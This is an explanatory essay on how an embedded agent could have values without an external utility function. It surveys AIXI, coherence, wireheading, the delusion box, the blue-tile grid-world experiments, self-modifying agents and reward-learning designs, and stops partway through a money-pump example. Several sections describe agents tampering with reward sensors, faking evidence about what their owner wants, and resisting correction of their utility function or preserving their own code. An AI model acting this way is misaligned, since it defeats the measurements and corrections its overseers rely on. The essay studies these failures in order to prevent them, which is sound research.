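# How an embedded agent can have values without an external utility function

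## What does an embedded agent lack when it has no external utility function?

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on, and is smaller than that world. People, animals and robots are all embedded agents. Much of the theory of rational choice instead describes an agent that stands apart from its surroundings, takes in information through one channel, acts through another, and scores the results with a utility function. This function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better, and the agent tries to bring about outcomes with high numbers.

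No one outside the world judges how well an embedded agent is doing. Its beliefs, its wants and whatever it uses to check them are all part of that world, where its beliefs can be wrong and its wants can change. Writers in computer science, neuroscience and philosophy have suggested that such an agent's aims might rest on coherence, meaning agreement among its beliefs, preferences, predictions and observations. The rival view is that the agent needs an external target, meaning a standard for its success that does not depend on its own beliefs, predictions or attitudes.

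### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the difference through two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may not know which one it is, but he knows everything that follows from each possibility. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach his brain.

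Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no controller for acting on it from outside, and her action is itself a fact about that world. Because she is smaller than the world, she cannot store even one complete and accurate description of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so events can damage or alter her. She can also alter herself, perhaps unintentionally changing her original goals.

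AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, is a well-studied mathematical counterpart to Alexei. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every computable environment that would have produced its history and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. An environment whose program has length ℓ gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it could not exist in any of them. It also never has to work out what deserves a reward, because it receives the reward with each observation.

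An embedded agent can still have a reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that are part of the "universe" they predict and that predict their own actions along with everything else. These are still reinforcement-learning agents, which choose actions for the reward they expect. Emmy's case is harder if she has no reward.

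### What it takes to use a utility function

Alexei runs each sequence of button presses through the game in his head, scores the ending, and picks the sequence with the highest score. He can immediately apply any utility function he is given, because he has endings to score and a function that maps button presses to those endings.

Emmy cannot store a table with a number for every state of the world. Even a toy world of 300 switches, each on or off, has 2<sup>300</sup> possible states, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and Emmy has to fit inside a few of those switches. A short rule, such as "the more trees the better", would not require a table, but she would need to know the number of trees in the world to apply it, and she only has the number in her model.

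*Values*, an online reference page on the theory of agents, concludes that an agent has to state its values in terms of its own world-model, which is a much reduced and probably lossy picture of the world. If the model is wrong, it is unclear what score the actual world should get. If the agent learns and replaces the model, its old utility function may refer to things that the new model does not contain. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, and it would happen to someone who valued the "vital spirit" in animals and then learned biology. An agent can also care about its own internal states, such as pain, in which case its model has to include the agent itself.

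Emmy also has trouble linking actions to outcomes. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent who cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten, she assigns probability zero to taking the five. The usual way to value an action is to calculate the probability of each outcome given that action, which means dividing by the probability of the action. For taking the five, this gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Alexei avoids this problem because he does not predict his own actions.

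A designer can still store a utility function in Emmy's memory. But she can apply it only to her own estimates of what the world is like and what would happen if she acted, so errors in those estimates carry over into the score.

A utility function can still describe an agent who has no external one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a ranking of finitely many options has a matching utility function exactly when it is complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, she also ranks C at least as high as A). If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can assign the three cities the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally 100, 7 and 0. The numbers only record a ranking the traveller already has.

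Scientists use the term "utility function" in this descriptive way when they study living things. The online essay *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* describes a hypothetical biologist who tries to work out what a bacterium believes and wants from a complete physical model of it. A reader commented on the essay that such systems "approximate" a utility maximiser only in a very loose sense. A speaker in the online dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* complains that people infer an agent's values from its choices, then cite those values to explain the same choices. Emmy may well have a utility function of this descriptive kind, but it would give her nothing independent to check her wants against.

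### Four things that "external" can mean

The word "external" runs together several things that an agent might have or lack.

One thing it lacks is a signal from outside. For example, AIXI's programmers might press a button whenever they like what AIXI has done. The signal does not depend on AIXI's opinions, but it is an event in the world, so a capable agent may find a way to cause it (the problem of wireheading). A signal also does not automatically become the agent's aim. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that a system trained to earn a reward often does not pursue that reward once it is in use, especially in surroundings unlike its training.

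A designer can instead write a function into the agent. Although the function is physically inside the agent, it still counts as external because someone else fixed its content and the agent's opinions do not change it. The boundary is less clear for animals. Evolution favoured organisms that reproduced, but, as Demski and Garrabrant remark, organisms want many other things too. Nobody wrote those wants into the animals, and the animals did not choose them.

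The target may also be a fact about other minds. A system built to do what its owner wants can be right or wrong about what that is, even when the owner gives no feedback. This target is outside the agent, but it depends on the owner's mind and changes if the owner wants something different.

Finally, there may be moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, as many moral realists believe. An agent's aims could then be mistaken, much as a belief about a mountain's height can be, even if the agent had no designer, owner or reward.

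These can occur separately. A thermostat has a setting that somebody chose, but it receives no reward and tracks nobody's wishes. A system that learns from its users' ratings has a reward signal, but it may still be badly wrong about what the users want. A castaway has no designer and nobody to please, but if moral realism is true, there are still things she ought and ought not to do.

The argument that an embedded agent must build its aims out of coherence because it has nothing external to go on depends heavily on which external source is missing. Emmy's small size is a reason to doubt that she can evaluate a designer's function on the real world, but not a reason to doubt that there are moral truths or that her neighbours have wishes she could learn about.

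### Kinds of coherence

"Coherence" is just as loose a word, and arguments about embedded agents often slide from one meaning to another.

An agent's preferences are coherent if they contain no patterns, such as cycles, that violate the axioms of decision theory. Someone who would trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A can end up with A again and less money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

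An agent's states can be inconsistent even when its preferences are not cyclical. Suppose Emmy gives a value of ten to standing at a certain door and a value of three to the room behind it, but sees no point in the door except that it leads to the room. Her value estimates then do not agree with her model. Self-consistency means that an agent's model, value estimates and predictions, including predictions of its own behaviour, agree with one another.

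Observational fit is agreement between what the agent's model predicts and what the agent observes. Statisticians can measure a failure of fit by surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If Emmy gave rain a probability of 0.9 and it rains, her surprise is about 0.11 (with natural logarithms). If she gave it 0.1, her surprise is about 2.3. Observational fit differs from the other kinds of coherence here because it depends partly on something besides the agent's own attitudes. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address. The drone will leave the pizza on the highway even if its goal, map and plan agree perfectly with one another.

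Philosophers who write about ethics usually have in mind more than consistency; they mean that judgements support one another. "It was wrong to lie to Ann" and "the soup is too salty" are consistent, but neither gives any reason to believe the other. The principle that friends owe each other honesty gives the judgement about Ann some support, and the principle gains a little support from fitting the case. When a person has adjusted particular judgements, general principles and background theories until they all support one another, philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium.

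### Direction of fit

Observational fit is an obvious place to start, since observations can correct an agent's beliefs. According to an old argument, however, desires relate to the world differently than beliefs do.

The argument goes back to a story in the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 book, which Sobel and Copp (2001) quote in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If bread is on either list but not in the basket, the shopper's mistake is in what he did, whereas the detective's is in what he wrote. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, writes that the detective fixes the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper fixes it by changing what is in the basket.

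A belief is like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, and a desire is like the shopper's own shopping list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit because it is supposed to conform to the world, and it is true or false. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit, and it is satisfied if the world comes to conform to it and unsatisfied otherwise.

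Michael Smith proposed defining belief and desire by how they respond to contrary perceptions. A belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire tends to last and to move the person to change things. Sobel and Copp reply that a driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. The perception would remove the belief only if the driver took it to be accurate, but taking it to be accurate is already a belief, so the definition is circular. They also describe a fair-weather fan whose desire for her team to win fades whenever the team is losing.

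These are good objections to the definition, but they do less to weaken two simpler points: a person can remove a mismatch between mind and world by changing either one, and a desire is not a mistake merely because the world does not yet match it. Sobel and Copp themselves accept that beliefs and desires are subject to different norms.

A more serious challenge comes from philosophers who hold that to desire something just is to believe that it is good. If they are right, facts about what is good could correct a desire, and the question of an external target returns in moral form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports David Lewis's reply that the proposal leads to inconsistency within a familiar form of decision theory, because rational agents revise beliefs and desires by different rules. Defenders have answered with other formulations of the proposal. One speaker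 in the dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* suspects that values and beliefs are the same type of thing, so that every change of belief also changes values, if only slightly. The dialogue presents this as speculation, and it would need a worked-out theory to show how an agent could learn what to want from evidence about the world.

### Two agents in one room

A small example shows how much observational fit leaves undetermined. Ada and Ben each have a room at 18°C and a switch with two settings, "heat" and "cool". Both correctly believe that "heat" has a 0.9 probability of bringing the room to 24°C, that "cool" has the same probability of bringing it to 12°C, and that otherwise the machine will fail and the room will stay at 18°C. The expected temperature is 23.4°C after "heat" and 12.6°C after "cool".

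Ada wants the room warm, and her utility is the temperature. Ben wants it cold, and his utility is minus the temperature. Ada compares 23.4 with 12.6 and chooses "heat". Ben compares −23.4 with −12.6 and chooses "cool".

Suppose both machines work. Ada's thermometer reads 24°C and Ben's reads 12°C. Each had given their reading a probability of 0.9, so each has a surprise of about 0.11. Their readings differ only because they pressed different buttons. If they swapped records, Ada's model would predict Ben's readings as well as Ben's model did. No reading on either thermometer gives Ada a reason to want what Ben wants.

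Levine's notation shows the same thing. It represents an agent's world-model as a pair (*p*, *T*), where *p* describes which states of the world produce which observations and *T* describes how actions change the state. The utility function *u* is separate. An agent's surprise at an observation depends on *p*, *T* and what the agent has already seen and done, but not on *u*, so replacing *u* with any other function leaves the fit unchanged. Levine gives the example that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb.

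An onlooker who sees Ada choose "heat" once also cannot tell whether she wants warmth and understands the switch, or wants cold and thinks the switch is wired backwards. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can settle such questions from behaviour alone, because many pairings of a model and a goal fit the same behaviour.

A natural objection is that Ada's model, as described, covers the room but leaves out Ada. An embedded agent is part of its world, so a complete model of that world would include her. Ada's model would then include the fact that she is about to choose "heat", and Ben's that he is about to choose "cool". The two models would therefore differ after all, exactly where the aims differ.

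That is true, but it does not explain where the aims come from. If Ada's prediction about herself merely reports a want she already has, it cannot be the source of that want. It could be the source only if she also acted as she does because she predicts that she will. Some theories use this possibility, and active inference, a theory from neuroscience, even represents the goal itself as a prediction. Others rely on the order among an agent's preferences, or on how its considered judgements support one another. The question for all of them is whether any further kind of coherence can fix an aim where observational fit cannot, or whether Ada and Ben could satisfy that kind too and still reach for opposite ends of the switch.

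## Can an embedded agent aim at a target outside itself?

Ada and Ben could not learn from their thermometers what temperature to want. Somebody else could tell them, which is how most artificial agents get their aims. Computer scientists have developed several ways to give an agent a target from outside. Most of the later designs exist because someone noticed how an earlier agent could score well without doing what its designers wanted.

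### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI, the ideal learning agent, has the simplest kind of target. Let *a* be its action at some step, *e* the percept that follows (the observation and reward together), and *r*(*e*) the reward, usually between 0 and 1. If *h* is everything that has happened so far, AIXI chooses the action that achieves the maximum in this rule:

*V*(*h*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*) × [*r*(*e*) + *V*(*hae*)]

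*V*(*h*) is the most reward that AIXI can expect from now until its last step, given the history *h*. For each possible action *a*, AIXI considers every percept *e* that might follow. It multiplies the percept's probability, *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*), by the sum of the percept's reward and *V*(*hae*), the most reward that AIXI can expect once *a* and *e* are part of the history. AIXI adds up these products for each action, and *V*(*h*) is the largest total. This definition is recursive, and the recursion ends at the last step, after which *V* is zero.

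The probabilities come from the weights that AIXI gives to possible environments. Among the programs that fit its history *h*, *P*(*e* | *h*, *a*) is the share of the weight on those that output *e* after *a*. Suppose only two programs remain, with lengths of 10 and 11 bits. The shorter one has twice the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 2/3. If pulling a lever brings a reward of 1 in the shorter program and 0 in the longer one, the expected immediate reward is 2/3. Pulling the lever would also reveal which program is right, and *V*(*hae*) includes the later benefit of knowing. This is why AIXI may explore, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

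The target enters the rule only as the number *r*(*e*). Programmers who want a clean floor have to make this number high when the floor is clean, and AIXI then pursues the number.

### Wireheading

Suppose a robot that follows this rule earns a reward of 0.8 a step for cleaning, because it always misses some dirt. It could also alter its sensor to report 1.0 whatever the floor looks like. Over 100 steps, cleaning earns 80, while altering the sensor earns 95 if the robot needs five unrewarded steps to reach it. If the robot plans *n* steps ahead, altering the sensor earns *n* − 5 and cleaning earns 0.8*n*, so the robot does better by altering the sensor and leaving the floor dirty whenever *n* is above 25, and the advantage grows with *n*.

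This is wireheading, which means raising the measured score by altering the measurement instead of achieving what the measurement was for. The word goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which an electrode in a rodent's brain stimulated "reward" directly.

The robot's rule is to maximise the number it receives, so the robot has not misunderstood the rule. As originally defined, AIXI is outside its environment. But anyone who built an approximation of it would have to put the reward sensor somewhere in the world, where the agent might be able to reach it.

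### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would fool themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the rest of the world that can change observations before the agent receives them. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action. They compared four agents that learn and plan much like AIXI but maximise different things.

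The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It does not know at first that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau work out how sure it needs to be to use it. Let *p* be the probability that the box exists and *r* the average honest reward. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least *p* per step. Not using it gives at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), since honest work earns at most 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. For the cleaning robot, with *r* = 0.8, this threshold is about 0.83.

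The goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. It uses the box if it can fake the right observations sooner than it can get them without the box. If three faked observations are enough and getting the right ones without the box takes ten actions, a 1/128 probability that the box exists makes faking worthwhile.

The prediction-seeking agent bears most directly on whether coherence could replace an external target. It gets 1 for each observation it predicts correctly and 0 for each one it gets wrong, so its only aim is for its predictions to match its observations. Ring and Orseau argue that it will program the box to show it something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, rather than study the world closely.

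Each wrong prediction rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so an agent that initially gives a hypothesis probability ρ makes about −log<sub>2</sub> ρ errors before believing it. Suppose the agent gives a total probability of 1/16 to all environments with a box, including the true environment, which has a probability of one in a million. It will make about 4 errors before it believes in the box and about 20 before it knows the true environment. Once it thinks the box more likely than not, it can avoid the remaining errors by no longer looking at the world. Its predictions then never fail, although it knows almost nothing about its surroundings. Active inference faces a similar difficulty, the dark room problem.

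The knowledge-seeking agent wants its observations to rule out as many environments as possible, so it gains most from unexpected ones. Faked observations can teach it little except that a box is faking them, so it keeps looking at the real world. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call most of their results "statements" and "arguments" because they do not have full proofs.

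The prediction-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents both have endogenous objectives, which are defined by features of the agent itself. Only the knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the real world, so an endogenous objective does not have to lead to self-deception. But this agent's only goal is to learn, so it would clean a floor only if cleaning taught it something.

Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box can report full reward to itself for as long as its code survives. In a special case they work through, the best agent of this type behaves exactly like one whose only task is to preserve its own code, so its behaviour no longer depends on the programmers' target.

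### Experiments with a blue tile

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, tested wireheading with AIXIjs, a program that runs an approximation of AIXI in simulated grid worlds. Their grids were between 7 and 20 squares wide. The agent receives a small penalty for moving and a larger one for bumping into walls, and it looks for a square that dispenses reward. One blue tile changes part of the agent's machinery when the agent steps on it.

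In the first version, the tile replaced the reward signal with a number of about 10<sup>16</sup>. In the other three, it altered the function that turns states into rewards, replaced the agent's observations with views of reward dispensers, or altered the process that produces observations. The agent wireheaded in all four versions.

The agents had limited computing power and sometimes failed to find the opportunity to wirehead, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently, as the calculation for the cleaning robot would suggest. The experiments are weak evidence about how often wireheading would happen elsewhere, because the experimenters supplied an easy way to do it and the agent knew from the start where the tile was. But they do show that an agent can have the incentive to wirehead, and act on it, without AIXI's unlimited computing power.

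Majha and colleagues also explain why a robot can benefit from altering its observations. A real robot has to compute its reward from its observations, so it can raise the reward by changing them. If the reward depended directly on the state of the world, the robot would gain nothing by changing what it saw.

### Judging plans by the present utility function

Suppose the designers remove the reward signal and give the robot a utility function that it applies itself. The robot evaluates a plan by predicting what it would observe and scoring that prediction with its current function. Abram Demski calls this an observation-utility agent. If the robot considers rewriting its function so that every scene scores 1, it predicts that it would then see a dirty floor. Its current function gives a dirty floor a low score, so it has no reason to make the change.

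In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues work out what this repair requires. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command instead of a move, replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1.

They define three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will keep choosing actions as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that modifying itself would change its choices.

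Suppose honest play is worth 0.8 a step by the present function. An agent that scores 1 whatever happens has no reason to play well, so suppose its play would be worth only 0.1. If each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, a constant amount per step adds up to ten times that amount. Counting from the step after the decision, the three agents get these totals:

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command | Choice |
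|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 1 | Plays on |

Everitt and colleagues prove general results for three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, because it sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same. A realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard had already shown, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will keep its utility function. Everitt and colleagues' result also covers agents that break ties however they like.

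The repair protects whatever function the agent started with, including a bad one. If the designers made a mistake, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned, the agent has a reason to stop itself from learning. The proof also assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it and how, but an agent too small to model everything about itself may not know this.

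Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic chess agent might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chessboard program, so that it sees a win that never happened. Its current function gives the highest score to seeing a win, even a false one. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, whose utility is also a fixed function of its observations, uses the delusion box. A designer could write a function that also depends on the agent's actions and gives low scores to histories in which the agent tampers with its inputs, but the designer would have to describe every form of tampering in advance.

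### Utilities over a model of the world

Hibbard proposed defining the utility function over the agent's learned model of the world. The agent uses its history to estimate the state of the world, including parts it cannot see, and the function scores the estimated state.

A robot that loses points for every bit of dirt it sees can improve its score by closing its eyes. Suppose it instead loses points for dirt it believes is there, and it believes with probability 0.9 that the floor is dirty. Closing its eyes gives it no evidence about the floor, so the probability stays at 0.9 and the score does not improve. A delusion box, which would show the robot a false picture of the floor, would not help either, because a robot that understands the box predicts that the floor will still be dirty. Cleaning the floor might lower the probability to 0.1, which would improve the score.

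Majha and colleagues raise a worry about this design too. The robot's belief is stored in its memory, so the robot might edit the belief or replace the routine that updates it. They discuss this without testing it, and say it is unclear whether the robot would still have an incentive to do this if it updated its belief correctly by the rules of probability.

The plan's score depends on which belief the robot uses to judge it. A robot that maximises the scores it will later compute has a reason to edit its memory. A robot that uses its present belief expects the edit to leave the floor dirty and the robot deceived, so it gives the plan a low score. The hedonistic and realistic chess agents differ in the same way over their utility functions.

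Hibbard accepts that his design needs an accurate model, but replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. This is a fair defence, since no design does well with a bad enough model. But Hibbard could discover his mistake by inspecting the pistol. It is harder to see how an agent could tell which of two models was right if both predicted all the same observations and differed only about the hidden states it cared about.

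### Learning the target from rewards

Somebody still has to write the utility function. This is difficult if the goal is as vague as making people happy, and more difficult if the function must refer to the internal states of a learned model that the designers cannot read. Rewards are easier to give. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) therefore keep the reward signal, but their agent assumes that its owner has a utility function and treats each reward as evidence about it. It is a separate question whether a person's pleasures and pains could likewise be evidence about values.

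The obvious version of this agent still wireheads. In Everitt and Hutter's example, the agent is playing chess and is unsure how much its owner values a loss. It assigns probability 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 to the owner and probability 1/3 to it being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way.

Suppose the agent considers losing on purpose and rigging its sensor to read 1. Only an owner who wants a loss would reward a loss with 1. If the agent trusts the reading, it will become certain that its owner wants a loss, and the loss will then be worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers to lose. This plan fakes evidence for the utility function that is easiest to satisfy, without changing the agent's record of possible utility functions.

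To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter compare the probability that the sensor will show each reward with the probability, under the agent's beliefs about the owner, that the owner would give it. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities are equal in every state the action might lead to. With a working sensor, a loss shows −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3, which matches the agent's beliefs about the owner. If the agent fixes the sensor at +1, the sensor shows +1 with probability 1, but the agent believes the owner would give +1 with probability only 1/3, so it may not fix the sensor. A loss with a working sensor is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

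Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this constraint, an action's value depends only on the states it may lead to and on the agent's current beliefs about the owner's utility function. The agent can still learn from rewards. They compare the agent to someone looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge should not change her opinion about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

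They also ran a small simulation with 20 states and 10 possible utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at its maximum. Under most settings, the agent with the constraint could choose only states with a working sensor.

The proof and the simulation are both about an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The designers also have to make the two sets of probabilities agree whenever the sensor works properly. Everitt and Hutter suggest doing this with a few situations in which the designers know the sensor is working properly. An accident or another person could still break the sensor.

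The constraint is a form of self-consistency that keeps the agent's evidence connected to the owner, but it does not specify what the owner wants. Two copies of this agent whose owners had opposite wishes could both satisfy the constraint and learn to want opposite things.

### What a goal refers to

Suppose Emmy wants her friend Ann to be happy. Emmy sees Ann smile and hears what she says, but never observes her happiness. In Emmy's model, Ann's happiness is a hidden variable that explains the smiles and words. Wanting Ann to be happy is different from wanting to see her smile, and an advantage of Hibbard's design is that it can distinguish the two. But it also makes Emmy's aim depend on a variable that might not match anything in Ann, or might combine several things that can vary independently.

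John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Some decision theorists let preferences attach to propositions, such as "Ann is happy". Emmy then wouldn't have to describe the whole world, but the proposition still uses the same variable. If Emmy builds a robot to look after Ann, the robot has to find something in its own model that corresponds to happiness in Emmy's model, and the two models may divide up the world differently.

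The problem worsens in an ontological crisis, when an agent replaces the model that its goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) argues that the agent must settle what the goal now means before it can plan, and that it needs a well-defined procedure for doing so.

For example, a forestry robot wants as many trees as possible, and in its model, every trunk is a tree. It then learns that an aspen grove with thousands of trunks can be a single plant growing from one root system. Suppose it could cut down a hundred trunks in the grove to plant ten seedlings elsewhere. It would lose 90 trees if each trunk is a tree, but gain 10 if each separate plant is a tree, as long as the grove's roots survive.

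Both ways of counting use the same biology and predict the same observations, so further study of aspens will not show which one to use. The robot needs to know why trees mattered to its owner. It should count trunks if she wanted shade and plants if she wanted genetic variety, and it could ask her which she wanted. An agent whose target is a person's wishes can therefore resolve some ontological crises that an agent with a fixed list of goals cannot.

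Many changes of model don't cause this problem. A cook who learns that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen still knows what to put in the pan. A new model causes the problem when the old goal can be translated into it in different ways that would lead the agent to different decisions.

### Learning goals from behaviour

The owner may not be available to answer questions, or may not know how to answer them. Designers can instead have the agent infer her utility function from what she does, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Everitt and Hutter fit this method into their framework by using her actions as evidence instead of rewards. The agent then needs to know how likely she would be to take each action if she had each possible utility function, which depends on what she believes and how good she is at getting what she wants.

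An observer who thinks a chess player is equally likely to want to win or to lose sees her give away her queen for nothing. If he assumes she is a good player, he might give this move a probability of 0.9 if she wants to lose and 0.1 if she wants to win, and conclude with probability 0.9 that she wants to lose. If he assumes she is so confused that she usually picks moves that defeat her purpose, he would swap the two numbers and conclude with probability 0.9 that she wants to win. Watching a hundred more moves would make him surer of his conclusion under either assumption, but he still would not know which assumption is right.

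Any behaviour perfectly serves some goal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a utility function that assigns the maximum value whenever the latest action is the one the agent's policy selects. In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out more generally that an observer cannot separate a person's goal from her way of turning goals into actions by behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. Choosing the simplest pairing does not solve the problem, because "she wants to win and picks the worst moves" is about as simple as "she wants to lose and picks the best moves".

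The observer can look for other evidence, such as the player groaning when she loses her queen, saying that she hates losing, and paying for lessons. These are also behaviour, so a sufficiently strange theory could explain them as the actions of someone who wants to lose. In practice, people assume that others are fairly competent at ordinary things and usually mean what they say. The player's behaviour does not prove these assumptions, but they may well be true, and an observer who relies on them may be right about what she wants.

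### How far an external target is usable

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that values cannot be expressed as a utility function. According to the paper, organisms' values are mostly implicit, and organisms tell good from bad through many mechanisms that evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts.

This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever write down a person's utility function in full, but it does not show that no such function exists. A function can depend on context, and it can match a complete and transitive ranking however complicated the mechanisms that produced it. The paper would need to show that people's preferences are incomplete or circular, which does not follow from their being complex. Either way, an agent can aim at someone's good without a utility function for her, as nurses do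 every day.

The difficulties with models and with behaviour concern how an agent finds its target and keeps aiming at it. A sailor with a bad chart may be heading for a real harbour and miss it. We can call the chart bad only because the harbour does not depend on it. Similarly, if Emmy is trying to make Ann happy but misjudges what will do so, she fails, even if all her beliefs are consistent with each other. She can pursue her target only by using her model, but her success depends on whether Ann is actually happy.

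How well this works depends on the target. If Ada's landlord asks her to keep the room at 24°C, she can check one thermometer against another, and no discovery in physics is likely to make his request unclear. Ann's happiness is a harder target for Emmy, but Ann can complain, and Emmy knows a good deal about people. It is much harder when the target is a hidden variable, nobody can correct the agent, and the agent has to act in situations unlike those in which it learned what the variable meant. Even then, some of its guesses may be better than others.

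A bigger limitation is that all these designs get the content of the target from someone else. The programmers choose what to reward, Hibbard's designer writes a function, and Everitt and Hutter's agent has an owner with wishes to discover. The castaway has no programmer or owner. To find an aim by the same methods, she must first decide whose wishes or which facts to consult, and she could not settle that just by getting a better sensor or model.

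## Do coherent preferences tell an agent what to prefer?

The castaway has no owner or programmer to consult, but she does have preferences. Decision theorists have identified conditions that preferences must meet to be coherent. If only one set of preferences met these conditions, she could work out what to aim at from the conditions alone.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem about coherent preferences. It concerns lotteries, which give a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes. If the castaway goes fishing, for example, she may have a 0.5 probability of eating fish and a 0.5 probability of eating seaweed. Levine lists the four axioms that her preferences among lotteries must satisfy:

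- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: her preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: a small change in probability does not abruptly reverse a preference. If she prefers fish to coconuts, she still prefers fish when it comes with a tiny enough risk of seaweed.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change her preference between them. If she prefers fish to coconuts, she also prefers a coin toss between fish and seaweed to a coin toss between coconuts and seaweed.

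According to the theorem, if her preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function *u* such that she likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ<sub>ω</sub> *L*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ<sub>ω</sub> *M*(ω)*u*(ω)

Here ω is an outcome, and *L*(ω) is its probability under *L*. The only other functions that work are those of the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, so she can choose the zero and the unit of the scale freely, as with temperature.

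Suppose she likes fish best and seaweed least. To find her function, we set *u*(fish) = 1 and *u*(seaweed) = 0, then ask her what probability of getting fish, with seaweed otherwise, would be exactly as good as getting coconuts for certain. If she answers 0.6, then *u*(coconuts) = 0.6.

She can now use the function to work out a preference she may not have considered. A 0.7 probability of coconuts, with seaweed otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.42, so she should prefer a coin toss between fish and seaweed, which has an expected utility of 0.5. If her preferences are coherent, this new one follows from her ranking of the three foods and her answer of 0.6. The theorem starts from preferences and produces a utility function that describes them.

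Suppose a second castaway has exactly the opposite preferences to the first. These preferences also satisfy all four axioms, and the function −*u* represents them. The same is true for any coherent preferences, so if a kind agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the opposite preferences, which are cruel, do too. Ada's utility was the temperature and Ben's was minus the temperature, so the axioms give no reason to favour one of them over the other.

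This also makes "maximise your expected utility" odd advice. Someone who satisfies the axioms already ranks lotteries by expected utility, and if they violate the axioms, they have no expected utility function to maximise.

### A money pump

A common argument for transitivity is that people with cyclical preferences can lose money for nothing. Suppose Emmy prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cherries, and cherries to an apple, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the exchange. She has an apple and ten pence. A trader offers her cherries for the apple and a penny, and she accepts. She then pays a penny to exchange the cherries for a banana, and another to exchange the banana for an apple. She has her apple back but only seven pence. Two more rounds leave her with an apple and one penny.

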